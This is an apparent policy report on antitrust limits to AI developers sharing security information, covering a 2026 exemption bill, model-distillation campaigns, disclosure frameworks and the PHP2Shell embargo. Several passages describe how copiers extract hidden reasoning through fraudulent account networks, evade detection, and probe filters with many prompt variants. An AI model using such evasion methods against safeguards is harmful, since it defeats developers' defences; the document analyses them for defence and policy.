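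Companies also lost some general guidance in December 2024, when the DOJ and FTC withdrew their 2000 *Antitrust Guidelines for Collaborations Among Competitors*. The guidelines explained how the agencies analysed joint projects and set out "safety zones" for those unlikely to do harm. One zone covered groups with no more than a fifth of the market, so it might not have helped the six members of the Frontier Model Forum (FMF). The agencies cited AI as an example of the changes that had made the guidelines outdated, but they offered no replacement. The Competitive Enterprise Institute notes that the agencies left the 2014 statement in force.

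In 2026 the agencies asked the public what new guidelines should contain. The Competitive Enterprise Institute asked for safe harbours (types of conduct that the agencies promise not to challenge) for work on both AI security and AI safety. It quoted a list by Alden Abbott, a former FTC general counsel, of conduct that the safe harbours should not cover, including bare agreements on price or output and exchanges of competitively sensitive information that the project does not need. Just Security reported that summer that RAND and the Council on Strategic Risks had also asked for guidance on AI, and that the agencies had issued none.

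Companies can already ask the DOJ for a business review letter, which states whether it would be likely to challenge a particular plan, or ask the FTC for an advisory opinion. Both often take months, according to Just Security. That may be acceptable for the rules of a new consortium, but it is too slow for a jailbreak that attackers are using today. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act guarantees that courts will judge qualifying joint research under the rule of reason, and it can limit damages to the actual loss. Felstead notes that the Act expressly excludes agreements to restrict output, so it would not protect a joint pause.

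### The 2015 Act's repeated expiry

The 2015 Act's long-term authority expired at the end of September 2025. Congress has since renewed it for short periods in stopgap funding bills, and it has lapsed between some of them. Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026) counts two lapses, while Matishak (2026), in *Major cyber info-sharing law would get a brief reprieve*, writes of "a handful". The most recent extension runs to 11 December 2026, as DiMolfetta (2026) reported in September in *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*.

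Three days before that date, the House introduced another stopgap that would fund the government through 19 March 2027 and extend the Act again, according to Matishak. The Act will lapse if Congress does not act in time. *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that banks, utilities and other industries have asked for an extension through 2035 in the annual defence bill. The Trump administration has repeatedly called for a multi-year renewal. The main obstacle has been Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible and wants any long-term renewal to include a provision against government pressure on social media companies.

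A lapse in the Act does not make sharing illegal, but the exemption does not cover warnings exchanged during the lapse. For those, companies have to rely on the rule of reason and the 2014 statement. The Act continues to protect what they shared while it was in force, so a consortium should record the date of every exchange. One of the renewal bills would have retroactively protected exchanges made during a lapse, but companies cannot count on that.

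The lapses also give some idea of how much the exemption matters. Daniel told Roll Call that there had not been "too much change" in sharing without a long-term renewal, although the uncertainty may have discouraged new organisations from starting. Daniel wants the Act renewed, and so has no obvious reason to understate the harm. But this is one person's impression of a field where companies already had years of practice. AI developers are more like the new organisations that may have been discouraged.

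### What the 2026 bill would change

U.S. Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks introduced the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* on 23 July 2026, with Representatives Bob Latta and George Whitesides leading it in the House. The bill starts from a list of AI security risks that includes help with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapons, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and the loss of human control over an AI system. Theft or copying of models by China, Russia, North Korea or Iran also counts if it poses a significant threat to national security. Many jailbreaks and capabilities of concern that fit the 2015 Act badly would fit this bill, although a jailbreak for writing ordinary scam emails would not.

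The bill would exempt three kinds of cooperation from antitrust law:

| Kind of cooperation | What companies could do | Notice to the DOJ |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Tell each other about a listed risk or how to reduce it | None |
| Assistance | Provide software, hardware, data, staff or other resources | None |
| Coordinated delay or limit | Agree to delay or restrict the release, use, development, training or testing of AI | In writing beforehand, with the specific risk and the scope of the restriction |

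A classifier is software and its training examples are data, so a company could give both to a rival on the same terms as a warning. The bill requires companies to notify the DOJ only of a joint delay or limit, where the antitrust risk is greatest. *The Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act*, a one-page summary from Sen. Adam Schiff's office, misleadingly states that companies must notify the DOJ "before any coordinated action".

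The bill would require companies that receive information or assistance to use it for AI security and to have reasonable internal controls on other uses. An engineer who received a rival's jailbreak collection, for example, should not be able to pass it to the sales team. The bill also rules out using these exchanges for price-fixing, market allocation, monopolisation, boycotts or sharing price and cost information. Unlike the 2015 Act, it does not mention customer lists or future competitive planning.

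The exemption would be an *affirmative defence*, so a company would have to prove that it qualified if sued. It would need to show that it more likely than not acted in good faith and for the "exclusive purpose" of dealing with a listed risk, although an insubstantial part of the action could serve other purposes. A company that joined a delay partly because its own model was late could have trouble showing this, and its notes from the time may matter more than anything its lawyers write later.

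The companies would have to notify the DOJ of a delay, but the bill sets no waiting period and does not require approval. The notice would stay secret and be exempt from freedom of information requests. The DOJ could ask a court to stop the delay if the companies failed to prove their defence, or if the DOJ showed that the delay was reasonably likely to increase AI security risks overall. For example, a delay among careful developers might increase those risks if it let a careless one take the lead.

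The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026), an earlier version that Latta offered in June, was stricter in some ways. It would have sent the notice to the FTC as well, and would have removed the protection if either agency determined that the companies were not acting in good faith. It would have exempted exchanging information and assistance to coordinate a delay, whereas the July bill expressly covers the agreement itself.

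Progress towards an exemption since then has been uncertain. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reports that senators had secured a narrow AI exemption in the annual defence bill earlier in 2026. In mid-November an exemption was still only a proposal, so a consortium should plan on the basis of existing law.

### Arguments over an exemption

Supporters mainly argue that legal uncertainty stops useful cooperation that a court would probably allow. Just Security describes safety researchers who need to contact a counterpart quickly, but whose company lawyers cannot approve it without a slow review of the facts. Small developers, with fewer lawyers, may not try at all. Agency guidance would help but would not stop private suits like the one filed in September.

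The evidence for this comes largely from people who want the exemption. Some of it consists of off-the-record remarks by company employees, and the Just Security article comes from people who advised the bill's sponsors. Developers also have commercial reasons to say little to each other, and legal risk is a convenient excuse. Still, FMF members have reported holding back from discussing how to counter adversarial distillation, the large-scale copying of a model through its outputs, so the legal concern has affected at least one exchange.

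Support for the bill extends beyond the developers. *Sens. Banks and Schiff Introduce Bill to Help American AI Companies* (2026), from Sen. Jim Banks's office, lists Google, several AI safety groups and the health sector's ISAC as supporters. It also quotes Gail Slater, who led the DOJ's antitrust division until early 2026. She accepted that sharing between rivals can endanger competition but thought the bill kept that danger small.

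Serving officials have been more guarded. In April 2026 Slater's successor, Omeed Assefi, said the division wanted the US to be an AI giant but also had to crack down on unlawful collaboration. According to Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026), Assefi was open to "creative solutions" but would not comment on reports that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were working together against Chinese copying. He neither approved nor threatened any particular exchange, so his remarks give a company's lawyers little reassurance.

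Officials became more critical when developers began to talk about slowing down together. The FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, had voted in 2024 against withdrawing the old guidelines. In September 2026 he doubted the sincerity of companies that asked for both more safety regulation and antitrust exemptions, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. The following month the administration called the companies' request "moat-digging", meaning an attempt to keep competitors out, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request a ruse.

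There is good reason for suspicion, because only a few companies can build the most advanced models and a cartel is easier to run with few members. Outsiders would struggle to tell whether a three-month delay was meant to fix a dangerous flaw or to spare the companies an expensive race. *AI & Antitrust* (2026), a November survey of antitrust experts by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, found almost no support for a special exemption. One expert pointed to a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. But many wanted guidance from the agencies, including faster business review letters. The Chamber published a selection of anonymous answers without counts, so the survey shows the range of opinion better than how common each view was.

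The Chamber asked about agreements to slow or coordinate the release of new capabilities, and Law360 describes a request for the same thing. Most of this criticism therefore concerns coordinated delay, and we can't infer from it whether the critics would object to an exemption for warnings, or even for shared filters. Congress could pass the bill's provisions on information and assistance without the one on delay. This would remove much of the legal doubt about everyday exchanges without trusting a handful of rivals to decide together when to compete.

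### European Union rules

A warning sent to a company active in Europe must also comply with Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which prohibits agreements and "concerted practices" that restrict competition by their object or effect. As with a per se offence, the authorities need not prove that a restriction by object caused actual harm, but companies can still argue for an exemption. To get one, they must show that the agreement brings technical or economic progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, restricts competition no more than necessary and leaves real competition in place. Felstead notes that the EU considers joint research most likely to meet the progress condition when the partners contribute complementary skills or assets.

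The EU rules can apply to an exchange of information even without an agreement. If one company reveals its future prices to a rival at a single meeting and the rival stays in the market, the authorities may presume that the rival took those prices into account. The European Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors treat exchanges about future prices and production capacity as among the most serious. Reports of attacks reveal much less about how a company will compete. The EU's NIS2 directive on cybersecurity encourages organisations to exchange such reports voluntarily, but it does not exempt these exchanges from Article 101.

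In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW about €875 million over talks with Daimler about AdBlue, a fluid that cleans diesel exhaust. Daimler avoided a fine because it had revealed the cartel. The three carmakers had agreed on the size of their AdBlue tanks and had assured each other that none would clean exhaust better than the law required. The Commission did not object to their work on a common filler neck, quality standards for the fluid or shared dosing software. AI developers could similarly build a filter together, but they should not agree to avoid building better ones.

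## Model copying, where detection was discussed and response was not

Competition law seems to have held back the response to *adversarial distillation*, in which a developer trains its model on the outputs of another company's model, at scale and against that company's terms, to copy its abilities. In April 2026 Bloomberg reported that three rivals had begun sharing information to detect it. Two months later the director of the Frontier Model Forum (FMF), the channel they were using, told Congress that members had not discussed how to counter it.

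### How one model learns from another

Distillation is an ordinary training method in which a developer sends many questions to a strong "teacher" model and trains a weaker "student" on the answers. Google, for example, makes its fast, cheap Gemini Flash models by distilling its larger ones (Toner, 2026, *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*). Academics also distil commercial models for research, and most people in the field accept this if the result does not compete with the original.

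A copier can collect the teacher's answers and train the student to produce similar ones. It can also have the teacher grade the student's attempts, and reward the student for good grades. The most useful material may be the reasoning that the teacher writes before its final answer. Companies usually hide this reasoning or show only a summary, so copiers try to trick the model into writing it out. When OpenAI trained students on coding and defensive security tasks, those given the exact reasoning did better than those given summaries, according to O’Shei (2026), in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*.

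Distillation lets a developer speed up or skip some of the work of building a model, especially producing training data, but the developer still needs its own model, chips and engineers. Toner told the Senate that public information does not show how much distillation has helped Chinese companies, and thought distillation was unlikely to be the main reason they keep up.

### The disclosures of February 2026

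Google and OpenAI reported distillation on 12 February 2026, and Anthropic followed on 23 February. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) has the most detail. The company said three Chinese developers had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with its model, Claude. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described one campaign against Google's Gemini.

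| Company that reported it | Alleged copier | Scale | Main targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | DeepSeek | Over 150,000 exchanges | Reasoning, grading, and answers that would satisfy Chinese censors |
| Anthropic | Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million exchanges | Tool use, coding, data analysis and computer vision |
| Anthropic | MiniMax | Over 13 million exchanges | Coding and tool use by AI agents |
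| Google | Not named | Over 100,000 prompts | Reasoning in languages other than English |

OpenAI told the House of Representatives' committee on China that it had seen accounts linked to DeepSeek employees reach its models through third-party routers that hid where the requests came from, according to The News. Taipei Times (2026) quotes OpenAI's complaint that DeepSeek was trying to "free-ride" on American developers' work.

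Google's disclosure described copying attempts by researchers and private companies around the world, and its case study did not name a country, though people often cite it with the other two disclosures as evidence of Chinese copying.

Anthropic said it had identified the culprits with high confidence, partly from network addresses and details attached to the requests. In Moonshot's case, those details matched the public profiles of senior staff. This is still one company's account of its competitors. In September 2026, three US agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, supported it in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*, which named the same three developers as well as Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies may have relied partly on evidence from the American companies, so their advisory is not necessarily independent confirmation.

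### Why one company sees only part of a campaign

Anthropic's figures average roughly 700 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer could also reach. A single prompt may look harmless too. In one of Anthropic's examples, the user asks the model to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning in full. Such a prompt becomes suspicious only when hundreds of coordinated accounts together send variations of it tens of thousands of times.

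Copiers also make the accounts hard to connect. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so Chinese developers buy it from resellers that run large networks of fraudulent accounts. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the copying with other customers' requests. Some of the accounts were on cloud platforms rather than Anthropic's own service, so a cloud provider might hold evidence that Anthropic lacked.

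NSA, CISA and FBI say that the Chinese companies also spread their campaigns over several providers to avoid detection at any one point, and try to take the best abilities of each American model. One developer might therefore see only the coding questions, and another only the mathematics. Anthropic identified some campaigns with the help of industry partners that had seen the same people on their own platforms.

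Some copying may leave no useful trace. Copiers can buy other people's conversations with a model, in which case the model's developer would have seen only ordinary customers. *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Martindale, 2026) describes this as harder to prevent than direct attacks, which may be fairly simple to stop.

### What the rivals shared, and what they did not discuss

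On 6 April 2026, Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* reported that the three companies were sharing information through the FMF to detect distillation that broke their terms of service. The report relied on unnamed people familiar with the matter. Anthropic had already said in February that it was sharing technical indicators with other AI developers, cloud providers and the authorities.

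Chris Meserole, the FMF's executive director, described the limits of this cooperation at a House hearing on 4 June (transcript in Hendrix, 2026, *House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hosts Hearing on AI Security*). Asked about Chinese models, he said that the information needed to counter distillation was scattered across the industry. He said that because of antitrust law, FMF members had taken "a fairly conservative approach" even to discussing how to identify distillation, and that they had not discussed how to counter it at all.

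The subcommittee's chair, Andy Ogles, later asked whether antitrust law was a concern. Meserole repeated that members had not discussed countermeasures, which he blamed on a lack of clarity about what the law allowed. *Written Testimony of Chris Meserole* (2026) asked for clear guidance on what companies may share and added that guidance on distillation would be especially valuable.

Despite its headline, in which the companies "unite to combat" copying, the April report can be consistent with this if the companies exchanged some signs of copying through the FMF but went no further there. The report describes sharing for detection, and Meserole's remark implies that members had discussed detection, if cautiously. He was speaking only for the FMF, so two members may have discussed countermeasures privately.

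Toner gave a similar account to the Senate on 22 April. She said that AI companies were sharing some information about distillation under the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, but that private conversations suggested their lawyers were advising them to limit that sharing. Just Security was right that US companies had no coordinated response to distillation, but it went too far in writing that they "are not collaborating with each other" to stop it.

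Identifying and countering distillation do not correspond exactly to threat intelligence and mitigations. A list of suspicious accounts is threat intelligence, but a classifier that finds such accounts is a mitigation. A conversation about how to identify distillation could easily move from threat intelligence to mitigations, which may be one reason the members were careful even when discussing identification.

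### Signals to pool and responses to make alone

CNAS has listed four kinds of information that companies could share to counter distillation, according to Just Security. Each can help connect accounts at different companies, but a copier can try to disguise each one.

| Signal | What it might show | How a copier might avoid it |
|---|---|---|
| Account indicators | Many accounts use the same payment card | Open accounts with different cards |
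| Network origins | Requests come from a known reseller's addresses | Use another proxy |
| Behaviour patterns | Accounts work in step or ask very similar questions | Vary the timing and add ordinary questions |
| Hashed prompts | The same prompt appears at two companies | Change a word, which changes an ordinary hash |

Anthropic saw variations of a prompt rather than exact copies, so ordinary hashes would probably miss much of a campaign. Behaviour patterns should stay useful for longer, because a copier needs a large number of answers on the same few subjects. But they are harder to share without revealing how a company's detector works.

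Each company chooses its own response. Banning accounts is the simplest, but the resellers replace them. Rate limits, which cap each account's requests, work badly against large networks. A network of 20,000 accounts, each limited to 100 requests a day, could send two million a day and match MiniMax's 13 million exchanges within a week. Stricter checks on new customers make each account harder to replace. Anthropic has strengthened these checks for education, security research and startup accounts, which copiers had exploited most often.

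Other defences make the answers less useful. Google says it can degrade the performance of student models in real time. OpenAI's latest defences protect its models' hidden reasoning. According to O’Shei, one classifier checks whether a model is leaking its reasoning into the instructions it sends to outside tools. Another defence discards the reasoning if a user goes back and edits an earlier message. In OpenAI's internal tests, attempts to extract reasoning from earlier prompts succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra. Copiers will look for attacks that OpenAI didn't try, and they can still train on the final answers.

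OpenAI had a recent reason to work on this. Its *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published on 30 September, describes an attempt that began in early July to extract protected reasoning. The operators manipulated their exchanges with the model rather than breaking OpenAI's encryption or getting into a database.

A company can also restrict who gets access to a new model. Anthropic first offered its Mythos model only to trusted partners, which reduced the risk of copying as well as misuse. But a copier can turn to a similar model that is easier to access. Just Security reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, has said Moonshot distilled Fable, Anthropic's more constrained model, to develop Kimi K3.

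One company can sometimes help the others without any agreement between them. In January 2026 Google took down a large network of proxies running through home internet connections. Sandra Joyce, who leads Google's threat intelligence group, told the June hearing that this disrupted more than 500 groups and that the network's users included distillers. Removing shared infrastructure hinders a campaign against every developer it targets, whereas closing an account protects only the developer that closes it.

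### How a blocked campaign can move

A made-up example shows why separate responses may not be enough.

1. A developer wants two million worked answers to coding problems. It pays a reseller with accounts at Companies A and B.
2. The reseller's software divides the questions among thousands of accounts at Company A and mixes them with other customers' requests.
3. Company A notices that 3,000 accounts are sending variations of the same prompt, and closes them.
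4. The software detects the failed requests and sends the remaining questions to Company B. The reseller begins opening new accounts at Company A.
5. Company B sees a few thousand new customers asking about code. It has to begin the investigation that Company A has just finished.
6. The developer trains its model on the answers it has collected from both companies.

If Company A shares its indicators at the third step, Company B can search for the same payment cards and prompt structure when the new customers arrive, which could save days. But Company B still has to decide how to respond, and if it is slower or more lenient than Company A, the copying will continue there. Company A's defence may even send the copier to Company B.

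The NSA, CISA and FBI report that when a company blocks one route, the copiers' systems automatically switch to another, such as a cloud provider or a service that offers several companies' models. The agencies say these systems also test the quality of the answers to detect countermeasures. Campaigns can also change direction quickly. When Anthropic released a new model, it saw MiniMax move nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

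Neither source documents a particular campaign moving to a rival after one company blocked it. Switching may also give the copier worse results, because models have different strengths. If Company A's model is much better at coding, Company B's answers will be a poorer substitute.

### Antitrust fear or self-interest

The companies' behaviour fits the antitrust explanation. Members were cautious about exchanging facts and avoided discussing a joint response, which carries more legal risk. Meserole and Toner both attributed this to legal concerns.

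However, a company can overestimate its legal risk. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, Miller argues that developers have more room to work together on safety than the debate over an antitrust waiver suggests. The lack of any conversation about countermeasures may be due more to cautious lawyers than to what a court would forbid.

Commercial self-interest is harder to assess because it could encourage or discourage cooperation. Tech Brew points out that fewer people will pay for a model if a cheap copy is nearly as good. All the leading developers therefore have a reason to prevent copying, which is not true of every safety problem. If they cared only about money, we might expect them to cooperate more on this threat than on most.

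But each company also has reasons to keep its defences to itself. A copier that fails at one company may go to a competitor. Strict identity checks can drive away legitimate customers, so a company may hope its rivals introduce them first. Detailed advice on protecting a model's reasoning could reveal how the product works. Just Security considers antitrust fears the central obstacle, but accepts that competition and personal rivalries may also limit cooperation.

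OpenAI's report on its defences is some evidence against pure self-interest, because its rivals can read it too. It also shows that a company can share a general description of a mitigation by publishing it, without talking privately with competitors. But a description is much less useful than a working classifier, and OpenAI had its own reasons to tell customers and copiers that its models were harder to distil.

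Fear of antitrust law better explains why members discussed detection but not response. It is uncertain whether they would share much more without that fear. Clear government permission would help answer this, because any remaining reluctance would be easier to attribute to commercial interests. The Trump administration promised in April to help companies coordinate against distillation, but no antitrust guidance had followed by the summer.

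### Is copying a safety problem?

Critics can reasonably object that complaints about distillation are partly a business grievance. Google Threat Intelligence Group calls distillation a form of intellectual property theft and says that it does not usually put ordinary users at risk. The risk is mainly to companies that develop and sell models. Their position in US law is weaker than the word "theft" suggests. Tech Brew notes that AI outputs cannot be copyrighted, so developers have relied on their terms of service. Fortune (2026) also raised the question of where standard industry practice begins.

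China has treated the matter as economic rivalry. In April, Chinese state media called the companies' cooperation evidence of American "anxiety over China's rapid progress", according to Semafor's *US AI firms team up in bid to counter Chinese ‘distillation’* (2026). Martindale reported that by September, China was threatening countermeasures if the US tried to constrain Chinese models.

The safety argument is that a student model can learn a dangerous ability without learning the teacher model's safeguards. A company can monitor people who use its model through its own service, but not people who download a similar model released by a copier. Meserole warned that attackers could then use the copied abilities without worrying about safeguards. At the hearing he also said that the American lead had shrunk from 12–18 months to about 4–6 months, and linked this to the growth of distillation.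 The timing is consistent with that link, but Chinese researchers' own work and other technology theft could also have narrowed the gap.

The strength of this argument depends on what the copier takes. Copying a model's spreadsheet skills mainly threatens revenue, while copying its ability to find and exploit software flaws could make attacks easier. Large coding campaigns, such as the one Anthropic attributed to MiniMax, are hard to classify because coding skills are useful for both commercial work and attacks. The FMF's agreement covers attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model, so members can report the fraudulent accounts in either case, though some campaigns are more urgent than others.

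Countermeasures have drawbacks too. Toner warned that concentrating on distillation could take staff away from detecting Chinese use of American models for cyberattacks. She preferred measures that help against several kinds of misuse, such as sharing threat intelligence. O’Shei objected to hiding reasoning because customers use it to notice when an AI agent is going wrong. If every developer hid it to stop copying, customers could lose that early warning.

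## Deciding what to publish and what to keep inside the group

OpenAI published an account of its defences against copying, which both rival developers and copiers could read. A company that learns something about an attack can publish the information, send it to every member of its consortium, send it to a few named people, or keep it to itself. It should choose separately for the threat record and the mitigation record. The mitigation usually needs more protection when the attack is a jailbreak, but if the attack exploits a flaw in widely used software, the company should hold back the working attack, while the fix has to reach everyone.

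### Labels for each level of release

Security teams already have a common set of labels for this. FIRST, an international association of incident response teams, maintains them in its *Traffic Light Protocol (TLP)*. The sender marks each item with a colour to show how far recipients may pass it on. The protocol defines four labels, one of which has a stricter variant.

| TLP label | Who may see the item | Release level in a consortium |
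|---|---|---|
| CLEAR | Anyone | Public |
| GREEN | The recipient's wider community, but not through public channels | Members and trusted outsiders |
| AMBER | People who need to know in the recipient's organisation and among its clients | Members and the clients they protect |
| AMBER+STRICT | People who need to know in the recipient's organisation | Members only |
| RED | The individual recipients and nobody else | Named recipients |

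Information that a company does not release needs no label, since TLP only governs what recipients do.

A consortium could misread some of the definitions. If the sender of a GREEN item does not define "community", recipients should assume that it means everyone who works in cyber defence. A company that uses GREEN without defining the term, intending the item only for the consortium, has therefore allowed a much wider audience. FIRST also allows "organization" to include all the members of an information-sharing body, so a consortium should write down whether AMBER+STRICT covers one company or all of them. The finance sector's ISAC, FS-ISAC, has adapted the labels in this way. Its version of AMBER lets a member pass an item to a service provider only if the provider's contract requires it to keep the information confidential.

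An engineer who receives a RED item may not show it to a colleague who wasn't named as a recipient, even if that colleague would have to build the defence. The sender should find out who will do the work and name them all as recipients at the start.

TLP labels specify who may see an item but not what they may use it for, so a consortium still needs something like the Frontier Model Forum's list of covered uses. The sender may add limits on use to any label, and recipients must follow them. A recipient who wants to share an item more widely than its label allows has to ask the sender first.

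### Swire's model of disclosure

Security experts have two contradictory slogans about secrecy, the programmers' "no security through obscurity" and the wartime poster's "loose lips sink ships". In *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* (2004), the law professor Peter Swire tried to work out when each is right by asking how much a disclosure would help attackers and how much it would help defenders. Rating each effect as low or high gives four cases. The AI examples in this table are illustrations and are not Swire's own.

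| Case | Help to attackers | Help to defenders | Example from AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open source | Low | High | A general way to counter a jailbreak that attackers already know |
| Military | High | Low | The number of matches that gets an account suspended |
| Information sharing | High | High | A new jailbreak that works on several companies' models |
| Public domain | Low | Low | The fact that people can jailbreak chatbots |

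Consortia exist mainly for the third case. A new jailbreak is useful to both attackers and defenders, so the sender wants only the defenders to receive it. Swire concluded that secrecy works best when defenders can reliably identify one another and someone has the authority to put a defence in place. Disclosure works better when many outsiders, such as the owners of millions of websites, use the product and nobody can contact only the friendly ones. Six AI companies with a signed agreement come close to meeting the conditions for secrecy, though none can order another to act.

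Secrecy also becomes less effective as attackers keep testing a defense. A hidden trapdoor may stop the first burglar, but it won't stop one who can come back every night and test a different floorboard. Swire thought computer security often resembles the second case, because attackers can probe a firewall or a program repeatedly with little effort. They can probe a chatbot's filter in the same way. An attacker who sends a thousand slightly different prompts and notes which ones get through will learn roughly where the threshold is, without any leak. Closing accounts makes this harder but does not prevent it.

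A monitoring rule may be worth keeping secret for longer than the threshold of a filter that refuses a prompt on the spot, because the person being monitored gets no response to learn from. If a company reviews traffic silently and closes accounts a week later, the attackers cannot easily tell which request gave them away. Swire's model has a variable, L, for how much an attacker learns from each attack, and Shostack + Friends Blog's *Swire on Disclosure* (2004) notes that Swire thought secrecy helped a great deal in surveillance.

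The model drew objections when Swire circulated it. Aitel, who worked at the security firm Immunity, rejected the comparison between computers and physical security because people notice when someone steals their chair but may not notice that someone has broken into their network. An AI company's threshold may therefore stop being secret long before anyone there finds out. Another reader, David Byrden, objected that the model treated disclosure as all or nothing, when people who favour disclosure do not want to reveal every detail. Farber (2004) forwarded his message in *more on A Model for when Disclosure Helps Security*. Byrden's objection supports splitting a report into records and deciding line by line what to publish.

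### A flaw with a patch and one without

Software researchers who find a flaw usually tell the maker, wait for a patch and then publish. When OpenAI delayed the release of its GPT-2 language model in 2019, people on both sides of the argument over the delay borrowed ideas from that practice. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, warned that the practice might not suit AI, because software flaws are unusually easy to fix.

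Shevlane and Dafoe judge a disclosure by what it adds for attackers and for defenders. For attackers, they first ask whether the attackers would have obtained the knowledge anyway, by discovering it themselves or hearing it from other attackers. Researchers often justify publishing by saying that someone else will soon publish the same result. Shevlane and Dafoe don't accept this reason, and say researchers should ask what rule they would want their whole field to follow.

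The attackers must also be able to use what they read. Those who gain most are skilled enough to apply the knowledge but not to discover it. The form of the release affects who they are, because a written description of a method mostly helps experts, while a ready-made tool helps almost anyone.

The same two considerations apply to defenders, along with three more: how many extra people will work on a solution, whether an effective solution exists, and how hard it is to spread. The table applies these factors to a typical software flaw and to Company A's fictional split-question jailbreak.

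| Factor | Software flaw with a patch | Split-question jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| Would attackers find it anyway? | Often, because programs contain many flaws | Probably the general idea, but not every working prompt |
| Could they use it? | Easily, if the release includes attack code | Easily, if the release includes prompts |
| Would defenders find it anyway? | Perhaps not, as it is one hidden flaw among many | They may know the method but not that it works on their model |
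| Who else would work on a solution? | The maker and outside programmers | Mostly the few companies that run such models |
| Does a solution exist? | Yes, the patch removes the flaw | Partly; Company A's filter still misses 4% |
| How hard is it to spread? | Easy where updates are automatic | Hard, because each company has to adapt it |

The first column supports publishing once the patch is ready, while the second supports telling the public no more than the general method and sending the prompts only to companies that can test them.

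Other fields besides AI have flaws that nobody can patch. In 2003 a researcher showed how to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key. The only complete remedy was to replace the whole lock system, and locksmiths called the publication irresponsible. Shevlane and Dafoe also discuss criminals who faked a chief executive's voice on the telephone, exploiting people's habit of recognising one another by voice. That habit is useful and very hard to change.

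Knowledge of a defence can help attackers too. Researchers built Grover, a model that writes fake news articles, and a detector for those articles. When they removed the articles that the detector caught, the rest were harder to detect, unless the detector had been trained on many articles filtered this way. If Company A's classifier leaked, attackers could use it to filter their own output in the same way.

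Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would harm security in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than in computer security. They considered only security, so a publication that harms it may still be worthwhile because it advances science or lets outsiders hold a company to account. Their argument is also theoretical, but there is some evidence from real attacks on ordinary software. *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* compares flaws that researchers disclosed in full with those they disclosed in a limited way. Full disclosure made attacks spread faster and reach more targets, and it raised the risk of a first attack. This supports starting with a limited release, though jailbreaks may spread differently.

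### How the PHP fixes gave away the flaws

Attackers can use a patch to find the flaw it fixes. They can compare the old code with the new, work out what was wrong with the lines that changed, and then attack anyone who has not yet installed the patch. The mitigation is therefore also threat intelligence, and releasing it starts a race between attackers and the users who need to install it. Attacks tend to rise as soon as a patch comes out and to fall later, probably because users have installed it.

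In October 2026 this happened to PHP, the programming language behind perhaps 70% of websites. The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) describes two critical flaws that could let an attacker run code on a server without logging in. In one, a request that reached PHP's memory limit at a particular moment left behind incomplete data, which PHP later treated as valid.

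A PHP developer saw the first signs of this problem in 2024, but nobody had found a way to exploit it. The security team considered several fixes, each with drawbacks, and could not agree on one. On 11 August 2026, the security firm Calif reported a working attack. OpenAI independently reported the same root cause that day, and on 24 August the security firm Wiz reported further ways to attack it.

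The companies involved tried to keep the flaws secret until everyone could have the patches. Krazit (2026), in *How the security community found the PHP flaws*, explains that AI models can now write attacks for a newly discovered flaw very quickly, so even a short gap between disclosure and patch would be dangerous. The fix was a large one, changing about 200 files and adding more than 10,000 lines of code, according to Pearlman (2026), in *PHP2Shell*. The group kept the secret for about ten weeks, and then lost control of it two days before the planned release:

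- On 17 October someone first tried to exploit the flaws, as Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*, reported. "PHP2Shell" is the flaws' nickname.
- On 20 October the flaws' catalogue numbers began to circulate online.
- Calif then published a video of its own working attack by mistake.
- On 21 October the security firm Chainguard published ready-to-run copies of PHP that contained the fix. It did so six hours before the planned release.
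- Later that day the PHP project released the patches, a day earlier than it had originally intended. Mass activity against servers began shortly afterwards.

The catalogue numbers revealed little beyond the existence of two flaws. The video showed that an attack was possible. Chainguard was the only one of the three trying to protect people, but its copies were probably the most useful to attackers because they contained the repaired code.

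Chainguard said it had already seen attempts to exploit the flaws and made a judgement call. Barnes (2026), in *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo*, argues that the reports of attacks do not hold up and that the decision was wrong. However, InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) says that Amazon recorded an attempt four days before the patches. If Amazon was right, at least one attacker knew something about the flaws before the leaks, and secrecy was protecting users less than the group believed.

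That still would not settle whether Chainguard should have published first. Its customers got the fix six hours early, while attackers could study it and everyone else who ran PHP had to wait for the official patch. Broadcom, which supplies similar copies of PHP, waited for the official release and published its fixed copies less than an hour later (Broadcom, 2026). Broadcom has a commercial reason to advertise this, but it shows that a supplier could keep to the agreed time with little delay for its customers.

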